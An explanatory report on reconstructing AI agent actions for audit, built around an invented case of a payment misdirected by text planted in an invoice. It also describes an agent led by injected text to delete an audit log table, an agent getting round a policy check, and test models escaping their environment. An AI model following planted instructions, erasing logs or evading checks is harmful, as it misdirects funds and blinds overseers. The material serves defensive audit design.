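# Accountability for AI agent actions: reconstructing what an agent did, for whom, with which credentials and on whose instructions

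## What does it mean to hold an agent's actions to account?

Holding an AI agent's actions to account means establishing, after the agent has acted, whether it followed the rules and who is responsible if it did not. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents can answer mail, change files, query databases and issue payments, and one agent can pass part of its work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. When several agents handle one payment and it goes wrong, it is hard to find the component at fault. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which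 the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, lists this difficulty among the risks of such systems.

### How a request becomes a tool call

A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a program that treats some of that text as requests and carries them out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the program reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the reply and the result. The model may then call another tool. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

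One piece of software chooses an action and another executes it, so the two steps may leave traces in different places. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the developer usually sees what ran only when the response comes back. The result of each call is added to what the model reads before it chooses the next one, so a document that an agent opened early in a task can influence a payment it makes at the end.

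In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for connecting models to outside systems, a call requesting the weather consists of a tool name, "get_weather", and one argument, the location "New York". A payment call could similarly consist of a tool name, a payee, an amount and an account number, with no explanation of why the model chose those values. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, based on the user's prompts and its understanding of the context. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse calls and that the client software show the user the inputs before sending them. The protocol also has no built-in sessions, so a server cannot rely on the connection to relate two calls. Developers who need to link them have to pass an explicit identifier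 from one call to the next.

Surapani and colleagues define a tool call broadly, as any request made through a model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. Putting file reads in the same category as payments makes sense for reconstructing what an agent did, because text the agent reads can lead to a later write.

Larger tasks often involve several agents. An orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents, each of which may get only a partial description of the user's original request.

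### Principals, credentials, instructions and records

In computer security, a principal is a party to which a system grants permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper that long predates AI agents, calls it "the unit of accountability in a computer system", so permission and responsibility are tied to the same name. Accountability is more complicated when several individuals use one principal, which the paper's glossary calls a protection group.

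Surapani and colleagues stretch the term to fit agents. For them a principal is any entity whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability bears on a tool call, and they arrange principals in five layers:

- the human user, whose request or consent starts the work;
- the operator, meaning the organisation that configures and runs the agent and gives it its credentials;
- the orchestrator;
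- the sub-agents;
- the systems that finally carry out the call, such as a database or a bank's payment service.

Legitimate authority starts with the human and should narrow with each delegation. Calling an orchestrator a principal means that an investigator must distinguish its authority from everyone else's. It does not mean that the orchestrator is legally or morally responsible.

A credential is a key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authenticating, which verifies who is making a request, from authorising, which grants access. An agent can be authenticated without being authorised. As Surapani and colleagues point out, it may hold a valid token but lack the authority for the particular request it is making.

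An instruction is any text that shapes what the agent does. The operator's settings and the user's request are instructions by design. An email or a web page should only provide information, but the model receives it as text alongside everything else, and an attacker can plant text in it that the agent follows as an instruction (prompt injection).

Authority and instructions therefore reach an agent by different routes. Surapani and colleagues represent these as two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. They argue that a system should check both graphs when the agent makes a tool call. An investigator needs both afterwards for much the same reason, since every transfer of authority can be valid even though the instruction that triggered the action came from a stranger.

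The audit record is the stored evidence of actions, approvals, hand-overs between agents, and the context of each. It may be a single log or be spread across the logs of several organisations.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people use almost interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which an organisation reaches when an auditor can determine whether the system followed its policies and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it generates, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from the evidence, checking them against policy and assigning responsibility. An audit can therefore fail to reach a finding if developers did not build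 the agent to leave enough evidence.

Their running example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The log may show the query and the email but omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person then approved a reworded version. Without a record of those events, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or succeeded in getting round it.

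Nian and colleagues write the outcome of a defensible audit as a tuple:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here, s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it occurred. The verdict ν is either "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that the supporting record cannot be changed unnoticed. Each of the five elements needs its own kind of evidence, and if any element is missing, the verdict is either incomplete or untrustworthy.

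Sometimes the evidence supports neither "comply" nor "violate". Suppose a manager must approve every payment above £10,000. If the record has no field for the approver, an auditor cannot decide whether such a payment complied, however many payments the log contains. Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let L be the record and π a policy that needs certain fields. If one of those fields is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the policy, then π(L) = ⊥, meaning "undecidable from the record". They admit that the result is not deep, but in practice it means that whoever designs the log determines which questions an auditor can answer, usually long before anyone has a reason to ask them.

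Auditability differs from observability, the traces and dashboards engineers use to watch software run. A dashboard can show every prompt and tool name but omit the approvals and the caller's identity.

Nian and colleagues mainly claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as something an auditor can establish from the record. A company could accept blame on much weaker evidence. The framework is more useful as a checklist of what an audit needs, but the checklist has gaps. Nian and colleagues don't formally prove that five slots are enough. They consider only rules that a machine can check, which excludes a rule like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer". Whether a system counts as auditable also depends on thresholds, such as the fraction of actions the record must cover,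 and they give no guidance on how high to set them. They have also not yet fully audited a single deployed system on all five counts.

### Why an ordinary access log falls short

In a conventional application, a user logs in, the system opens a session, and the access log ties each change to that session and so to the user. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a short chain that an auditor can check at one point, within one organisation. One name in the log is enough because the person who logged in also wanted the change, decided what it should contain and held the password.

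With an agent, those roles are split among several parties. A person requests a task, a model chooses the action and fills in the arguments, a program holds the credential and sends the call, and a service receives and executes it. The service can check the credential, and it accurately logs the identity attached to it. But a reader used to ordinary access logs will take the logged name for the person who wanted the action, when it may belong to software that works for dozens of people.

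Sub-agents add steps between a human request and the resulting action. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the add-on was chosen during the run. The action therefore can't be traced back to a human request, even if every party involved had a valid identity.

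Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider an authenticated call that nobody can attribute more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate. Such a call is surely harder to notice, but the general ranking seems doubtful, because a system that executes unauthenticated calls lets anyone use it. To indicate how common the gap is, they cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, with the caveat "if representative". Only 28% of organisations in the survey could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Because that figure requires coverage of every environment, the other 72% may well include organisations that can trace some of their agents.

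More entries of the same kind would not close the gap. Surapani and colleagues want systems to establish whose authority the agent exercised, for what task, through which chain of delegation, against which service, within what limits, and with what evidence, rather than which credential made the call.

### A misdirected payment

An invented case shows how these pieces interact. The people, the agents and the payment are all fictional.

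1. Dana, an accounts clerk, asks the orchestrator Ledger to pay the approved invoices of one supplier.
2. Ledger hands the reading to a sub-agent, Reader. Reader opens an emailed invoice that contains a planted instruction to use a new bank account.
3. Ledger hands the payment to another sub-agent, Payer, which asks for approval.
4. Omar, a manager, approves on a screen that shows the supplier and the amount but not the account.
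5. Payer sends £48,200 to the new account.
6. The bank's log names only "svc-finance", a service account, which is an account that belongs to software and not to a person.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a side effect such as a payment, the orchestrator passes this to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool accepts a valid credential. Any payment exceeds what the user delegated, so comparing the action with the request would expose the fault. Dana's case is harder because she did ask for a payment and Omar did approve one. The fault was in a single argument of the tool call, the account number, which Omar's screen left out.

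An investigator who starts from the bank's log entry would have to ask:

- What did Ledger, Reader and Payer each do, in what order and with which arguments?
- For whom did Payer act when it sent the money?
- Who or what could use "svc-finance", and did its permissions extend to paying a new account?
- Where did the account number come from, and how did text in an invoice come to work as an instruction?
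- What exactly did Omar approve?
- Could anyone have altered the logs, and how much could the investigator still establish if Reader's were missing?
- What, if anything, links the bank's entry to Dana's request?
- Who answers for the £48,200?

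## What does the Five Eyes guidance ask for?

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. Their cyber security agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for organisations that build, sell or run AI agents. Much of their advice would help an investigator reconstruct a payment like Dana's. But they don't specify what a usable record contains, so two companies could follow the advice and end up with very different evidence.

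### Authors, audience and status

The Australian Signals Directorate published the guidance on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. New Zealand's centre was still distributing that edition in September 2026, so it appears to be the current text. The agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They sort their advice by stage, from design to operation, and note at each stage whether developers, vendors or operators need it most.

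They divide the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** for example, a system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structure:** a failure in one agent or tool spreads to others connected to it.
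- **Accountability:** nobody can easily tell what caused an action.

The categories overlap, and the agencies' clearest warning about audit logs appears in the privilege category. In their example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity.

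The guidance is not binding. The agencies phrase their practices as recommendations and warn readers in a disclaimer not to treat the text as legal advice. *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, also describes the practices as recommendations. Other laws may still require some of the same records.

The Five Eyes guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A £48,200 transfer is unlikely to qualify. But the guidance also covers riskier uses. It recommends human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action and, for high-stakes actions, agreement among several agents as well. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which suggests that other tasks may follow.

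A later note from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), dated 24 July, is closer to this looser position. The directorate wrote it after OpenAI's models left a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. The models were being tested for hacking ability with their usual safeguards off. The note still encouraged organisations to adopt agents for cyber defence, starting with lower-risk uses and giving the agents more autonomy and privileges later. It also called for "comprehensive logging, auditing and accountability mechanisms", but did not explain what these should contain and referred readers to the May guidance.

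### Why the cause of an action is hard to find

According to the Five Eyes guidance, an agent may start extra tasks, create sub-agents or pass work down a long delegation chain without the operator seeing all of it. In Dana's case, the operator set up Ledger, Reader and Payer, so an investigator knows to look for three sets of records. If Reader had created another agent to open attachments, the investigator might not know that a fourth set should exist.

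Agents can also act differently when they receive identical prompts. The agencies say this is because the model's output is partly random, the other text in its context may differ, and the systems around it change. Engineers often find a fault in ordinary software by running it again with the same input, but this may not work with an agent. If someone gives Reader the same invoice a second time, it may ignore the planted instruction. Repeated runs could show how often the model follows such text, but the investigator needs a record from the original run to prove that it did so on the day of the payment.

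That record may be hard to use, because long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very big logs. The agencies describe these logs as often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. An organisation could therefore fail to find the entry it needs, even if it has stored it.

The agencies also list inaccurate output as an accountability risk. A model can fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible but made-up details, and an agent with access to documents may still draw on what the model learned in training. Its output often doesn't show which source each part came from. A wrong account number could come from an attacker's email or from the model itself, and an investigator would need to know which to work out who was responsible.

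Finally, tools may operate outside the boundary the operator monitors. The operator may see that Payer called a payment tool but not what the tool did next. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use this gap to send data out unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could leak data by accident. Agents can also work faster than people can watch them, so the operator may discover either problem only afterwards.

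The agencies' accountability scenario combines these difficulties. Several agents, each with a limited scope, share a task such as approving payments or updating records. One plans, another retrieves information and a third executes, and the outcome is wrong. Because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, the organisation struggles to identify which component or design choice caused the error. It then has trouble explaining the outcome, assigning responsibility and showing that it met its obligations.

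The division of labour matches the one between Ledger, Reader and Payer, but in the agencies' version ordinary mistakes could produce the same confusion without an attacker. The agencies don't say how an investigator would resolve the case or which missing record would have settled it. The case illustrates the problem well but is little evidence that the problem is common, since the agencies offer it as an example and not as a report of a real event.

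### The practices that serve accountability

The agencies spread the relevant practices across all four stages. The table lists each practice with the question it would help an investigator answer.

| Practice | Stage | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of actions and decisions by default | Development | What did the agent do? |
| Unified audit logs of exchanges between agents | Development | What did each agent do, and for whom? |
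| References to the sources of key parts of a response | Development | Which instructions or content shaped the action? |
| A distinct cryptographic identity for each agent | Design | Which credentials did it use? |
| A trusted registry that ties identities to authorised roles | Design | Which credentials did it use, and for which role? |
| Recorded chains of grants, with expiry times | Development | For whom did it act? |
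| Cryptographic signatures on authorised instructions | Operation | On whose instructions did it act? |
| No write access to logs for agents | Deployment | All of these, by protecting the evidence |
| Human review of requests to delete logs | Operation | All of these, by preserving the evidence |
| Named legal accountability and risk ownership | Deployment | Who answers for the action afterwards? |

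The agencies put only the logging, the unified logs and the source references under the heading "Accountability". An organisation that read only that part would miss, for example, the recorded grants, which are in the advice on third-party components.

The Five Eyes guidance asks for more detail about what the agent did than the table shows. It asks operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, use of memory, internal reasoning and decisions, and to log tool use and its results in a form people can read. It doesn't separately mention the arguments of each call. A careful engineer would probably store them anyway, but a log containing only "payment tool called, payment succeeded" would satisfy a loose reading of the guidance without showing an investigator the account number.

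A grant chain would record that Dana gave Ledger a task and that Ledger passed part of it to Payer. The agencies tell organisations to prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that an agent may delegate without approval if it records the grant and sets an expiry time, or that it may not. The agencies also don't expressly require the chain to begin with a person, so a company could accurately record that Ledger authorised Payer and omit Dana.

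The central idea on credentials is that each agent should be a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. If the company had connected to its bank this way, the bank's log might have shown Payer instead of "svc-finance". The registry would then show whether the company had authorised Payer for that role. The agencies want organisations to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running.

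The agencies also recommend that agents and services authenticate each other with mutual transport layer security (TLS), in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny authorising or performing an action. The agencies overstate what mutual TLS provides, because it shows each side which key the other holds but does not sign the messages they exchange. The bank therefore couldn't use the connection alone to prove to a court what Payer sent, let alone that Dana or Omar wanted it.

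Signed instructions come closer to that kind of proof, because a signature ties a text to a specific key and reveals later changes. A signed copy of Dana's request would show that she never mentioned a new account, and the text planted in the invoice would have no valid signature from the company. But Reader extracted the account number and passed it to Ledger in a message that could itself have a valid signature. That signature would show who sent the number, and the investigator would still need the source reference to find out where Reader got it.

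The remaining practices mainly concern the logs. If an agent has no write access to them, some other component must record what it does, and the agencies don't say which. They also advise holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them, which fits another of their scenarios, where an insider gets an agent to delete firewall logs. Finally, they want organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. This doesn't help reconstruct an action, but it lets a company decide who owns the risk before it loses money.

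### What the agencies leave open

The Five Eyes guidance doesn't specify a format for the record or list the fields an entry needs. This is a serious gap if Nian and colleagues are right that an auditor cannot decide a question when the record lacks a field the answer depends on. The guidance asks for human approval before high-impact actions, but none of its practices specifically calls for a record of what the approver saw. The company could have followed the advice on approval and kept only "approved by Omar". It would then be unable to show that the account number was missing from his screen.

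The agencies also don't say how to measure whether logs are complete. They repeatedly ask for "comprehensive" logs, but they also recommend storage-efficient logging, as long as the organisation loses no critical information, and they don't define "critical". The closest they come to a completeness check is recommending that organisations run several independent monitoring systems and compare agents' reports with system logs. This could expose a missing entry, for example if the payment system shows three transfers and Payer's log shows two. It would not tell an organisation what share of its agents' actions it has to capture.

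The guidance also doesn't set a retention period. If the company deletes Reader's logs after 30 days and the real supplier waits two months to complain about an unpaid invoice, the record of the planted instruction will be gone before anyone knows to look for it. The agencies' rule about deletion doesn't clearly prevent this, because logs that expire on a schedule might never generate a request for someone to review.

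The last gap is in joining records across organisations. A unified log of exchanges between agents covers Ledger, Reader and Payer, but the bank keeps its own log, and the agencies describe no shared identifier or procedure for matching the two. They concede that local logging rarely gives a full view. For investigations, they propose Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for an incident's causes across the whole system, including people and safeguards, instead of in one faulty part. It might lead an investigator to ask why Omar's screen omitted the account, but it can't recreate a link between the bank's entry and Dana's request if nobody recorded one.

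The agencies had some reason to leave out a detailed log format. They say that the relevant standards are immature and that tools for securing agents have gaps, so a format published in May 2026 might have gone out of date quickly. One document for five countries also could not easily suit every industry. The other omissions are harder to justify. Without waiting for a new standard, the agencies could have told organisations to base retention periods on how long errors take to surface and to record exactly what an approver sees.

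### NIST's open questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was working on the same problem before the guidance appeared, but was still mostly asking questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) sought advice for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way that others can verify, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny it.

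The areas that interest Booth and colleagues closely match what an investigator needs. They want to link user identities to agents, link actions to the identity of the software that performed them, and track where prompts and input data came from. The Five Eyes agencies ask for the sources behind key parts of a response. Booth and colleagues go a little further, because they are interested in the history of everything that enters the agent and want systems to use it both when deciding whether to allow an action and afterwards.

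The initial project covers only agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start because a company can control and observe its own systems. It also postpones the harder case, where a bank or supplier receives a request from an agent it neither runs nor trusts.

The questions drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails. They asked for durable logs and a clear separation between what a person intended and what the agent executed. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments but is still collecting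 feedback, according to the project's current web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

NIST gave firmer advice on 27 August 2026 in *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that drew on those comments. They argue that people who share their credentials with agents create gaps in accountability, especially in fields such as finance that depend on non-repudiation. Running an agent under a person's own local account causes a similar problem, because the agent can then impersonate that person. Fisher and Galluzzo agree with the Five Eyes agencies that agents need their own identities, and add that each identity should be bound to the user or system operating the agent. Giving Payer its own identity would improve the bank's log, and binding that identity to its operator would help connect the entry to someone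 at the company.

Fisher and Galluzzo are more doubtful than the Five Eyes agencies about human approval. They warn that when agents ask too often, people begin to click "allow" out of habit, and their approvals no longer support accountability. The two positions are compatible, since the agencies want approval mainly for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. But an investigator should infer less from a recorded approval when the approver handles many requests. If Omar approves 200 payments a day, his name in the log is weak evidence that he considered the one under investigation, even if his screen showed the account.

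NIST also warns that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in places that many people can read, including logs. If a log stores every tool call in full, anyone who can read it could find the credentials needed to impersonate the agent. The Five Eyes agencies recommend both protecting secrets and logging extensively, but they don't discuss how the two can conflict.

### Singapore's framework

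Singapore's framework is also guidance, but it is more concrete than the Five Eyes document on several points. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). After more than 60 companies commented on the original, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May and updated it on 5 June.

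IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity, and that the organisation tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It also wants organisations to record the capacity in which an agent acts, such as independently or on behalf of a named person. The Five Eyes agencies ask for no such entry. In Dana's case, that entry would show whether Payer made a payment for Dana or on a schedule, even though it used the same credential for both. IMDA adds that organisations should record delegations clearly and that, as a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have.

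IMDA tells organisations to decide first what their logs are for and to prioritise high-risk activities such as database updates and financial transactions. This is a practical way to limit the volume of logs, but an organisation that applied it too strictly might keep the record of Payer's transfer and discard the record of Reader opening the invoice. IMDA also suggests OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing activity through software, as one way to connect tool calls and system interactions. OpenTelemetry is closer to a common format than anything in the Five Eyes guidance, but neither IMDA nor the Five Eyes guidance lists the fields an accountability record would need.

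The Five Eyes agencies want a person to review requests to delete logs. IMDA goes further and wants organisations to make sure that nobody can delete the record of an agent's failures and problematic actions. But an organisation may not yet know which actions were problematic. Payer's transfer, for example, would have looked like a routine success until the supplier complained. To protect the record of that transfer, the company would have to protect records of seemingly routine actions too, for some period that IMDA doesn't specify.

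IMDA also suggests testing whether human oversight works by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very short response times may mean that people are approving without looking. These figures would help an investigator decide how much weight to give Omar's approval. IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and digestible while making the risk clear. The screen Omar saw was short and digestible but did not make the risk clear.

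Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, IMDA includes case studies from named companies, and one involves payments. Terminal 3, a data privacy firm based in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits, and a tamper-resistant ledger records each step, including blocked actions. Bank account details stay inside the secure hardware, so the agent works only with reference codes. If Payer had worked this way, text in an invoice probably could not have given it a new account number to use. The case study describes the design but reports no investigation that relied on the ledger.

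IMDA also pays more attention to outside suppliers. It advises organisations to set out each party's obligations in a contract and to ask suppliers for an identity token for each agent and for logs of tool calls and access. A company could use such a contract to secure access to a supplier's records before anything goes wrong. It would still need a way to match those records with its own, which IMDA doesn't provide.

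## What did the agent do?

The Five Eyes agencies leave it to organisations to decide which fields a log entry needs. To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs at least eight fields: the time, the agent, the tool, its full arguments, the result, the policy decision, any approval and a link to the preceding step. No standard prescribes this list, and a company with unusual rules may need more.

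### One record for one action

A record of Payer's transfer with all eight fields could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC |
| Agent | Payer |
| Tool | send_payment |
| Full arguments | Payee: the supplier. Amount: £48,200. Account: the new account number, in full |
| Result | The bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under the rule that a manager must approve payments above £10,000 |
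| Approval | Omar approved at 14:31:40, on a screen showing the supplier and the amount |
| Link to the preceding step | Omar's approval, in the same task |

A tool call's arguments often matter more than the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program should run. Setting the number to three may be routine, but setting it to zero switches the program off. Payer's transfer used the same tool, payee and amount as an honest payment of that invoice, and only the account number differed. A tool may also do more than its name suggests. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for vetting tools, doesn't rely on their descriptions alone because these may omit capabilities or side effects.

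A log that records a policy decision only as "allowed" is of little use to an auditor. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) wants the log to show which rules applied to an action, where the system checked them, what each check found and how the system responded. But such a log can only show compliance with written rules. If the company's only rule is that a manager must approve payments above £10,000, the log will show that Payer's transfer complied.

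The approval field should also record more than a name. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose a standard review screen that shows the action, the reasons for it and its likely effects. They also propose logging whether the reviewer approved, modified or denied the action. A company should also store the values the screen displayed, because the screen's design may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

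Many programs that run agents record far less than this. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of such programs, found no log of security events in 40% of them. Only 20% kept structured records with details such as times, user identities and operations.

### Where to capture an action

A company can capture the transfer in four places, and each one misses something.

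| Place | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Stated goals, plans and reasons | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| The program that runs the agent | Prompts, replies, tool calls, results, retries and hand-overs | Actions outside the program, and what a tool does internally |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Every call that passes through it, including refused ones | Calls that go round it, and most of what the model read |
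| The receiving service | What it actually executed | Attempts stopped earlier, and usually the reason for the call |

An agent's account of its actions is text generated by the model, so an investigator should treat it as a claim to check. Payer might report that it "paid the approved invoice to the supplier", which would be false even though it fit everything Payer had read. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide for developers, describes a similar failure in which an agent picks the wrong tool, receives outdated information and then summarises it accurately. Reader's account could be worse, because someone who plants text in an invoice can also instruct the agent to leave things out of its report.

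The agent's own account is still worth keeping. Khan and colleagues recommend logging an agent's goals, plans and intended tool calls alongside the outcomes. If Payer's stated intention was to pay the supplier's usual bank account and the gateway recorded a different one, an investigator would know where to look.

The program that runs the agent can usually keep the most complete record, since it handles both the model's replies and the tools' results. Its log should distinguish requested tool calls from executed ones. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a record for a call to a model, which may return an answer or a request to use a tool. That record shows any tool call the model requested, but the program may have changed the request, refused it or run it twice.

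A gateway is a separate program that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a component that applies the company's rules, and it logs each call with the decision. The log therefore includes blocked calls, which leave no trace in the systems behind the gateway. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Planted text leads it to request a database command that reads the user table and then deletes a table called "audit_log". If a gateway blocks the command, the database has no record of the attempt.

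The receiving service has the best evidence of what happened in the end. The bank's records show whether £48,200 left the account and where it went. But the bank has no reason to know about Reader or the invoice, and the only name in its log is "svc-finance".

Companies can also monitor a program from outside. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released the first stable version of a tool that captures traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code. Such a tool could reveal a connection that the agent's program failed to log, though it is unlikely to show what an approval meant.

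For payments, a gateway seems the best place for the main record, because it captures the full arguments before the money moves and the agent doesn't write the entry. The company would still have to block every other route to the bank and compare the gateway's entries with the bank's.

### Linking the steps

Separate records become a sequence through shared identifiers. In tracing systems such as OpenTelemetry, every record from one task carries the same trace identifier. Each operation within the task is a span, with its own identifier, a start and end time, and the identifier of the span that contains it. The trace of Dana's request would look like this:

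- Span 1: Ledger handles Dana's request
  - Span 2: Ledger hands the reading to Reader
    - Span 3: Reader opens the invoice
  - Span 4: Ledger hands the payment to Payer
    - Span 5: Payer asks for approval
      - Span 6: Omar approves
    - Span 7: Payer sends £48,200

In an example from Sentry, a research agent running on Anthropic's Claude makes three model calls and two tool calls, then calls a tool that transfers the work to a writing agent running on Google's Gemini. The writing agent's span is nested inside the transfer's span, so a developer can follow the work from one agent to the other. This works only if each program passes on the trace identifier. If Ledger's program dropped it when calling Payer, spans 5 to 7 would look like an unrelated task.

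A trace also leaves out some connections. Span 7 sits inside span 4, but nothing in that structure ties the payment to Omar's approval in span 6, so the payment record needs its own reference to the approval. Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. For example, the structure above doesn't show that the account number in span 7 came from the invoice in span 3.

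OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents, which set common names for these spans and their fields, are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development". The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The project as a whole is mature. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (21 May 2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, calls it ready for widespread production use.

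The field names have changed between versions. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes across five versions. One version replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and later ones added details of tool calls and conventions for the Model Context Protocol. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software uses an older version not to change which version it uses by default, so two agents in the same company may describe the same kind of event differently, and an investigator would have to search for both names. None of the changes on Greptime's list adds a field for an approval or a policy decision, so a company would probably have to define those fields itself.

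Adopting the conventions also takes work. Engineers report in OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a November blog post, that connecting each new agent framework takes substantial time. They are testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

### How much of the action does the log hold?

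Nian and colleagues define measures for how complete a record is. The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Dana's case has six relevant events: two hand-overs, the opening of the invoice, the approval request, the approval and the payment. A log that omits the hand-overs covers four of the six, so its ACR is 4/6, or about 0.67.

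An action counts as covered even if its entry contains only the tool's name, so record fidelity (RF) measures how complete the entries are. It is the fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect that appear in the record, averaged over all recorded actions. If the payment requires the eight fields in the table above and the log lacks the full arguments and the approval, the payment's fidelity is 6/8, or 0.75.

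The average can hide a serious gap. If the other three recorded events are complete, the log's fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 4, or about 0.94, even though the log doesn't contain the account number. The measure also gives every required field the same weight, so leaving out the exact time of the payment lowers the score as much as leaving out the account it went to.

Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) applies the same idea to stages of the work. Nian and colleagues group consecutive steps of the same kind into segments and calculate the share of segments that the record reveals. A second measure, gap burden (GB), is the total length of the missing segments, in steps or in time. Dana's case has five segments: a hand-over, reading, another hand-over, approval (the request and Omar's answer) and payment. The log without hand-overs reveals three of the five, so its LPC is 0.6 and its gap burden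 is two steps.

The measures are useful for finding gaps but poor at ranking them. A log that kept the hand-overs but lost both approval steps would have the same ACR (0.67) and gap burden, and its LPC would rise to 0.8, although most investigators would surely rather lose the hand-overs than Omar's decision.

The calculation above works because the case is invented, so the number of events is known. A real company would have to estimate the total from some other source, and that estimate would also miss any action that no log recorded. The company could run test tasks with a known number of steps, but these would only show how well the log records similar tasks.

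### Missing refusals, retries and approvals

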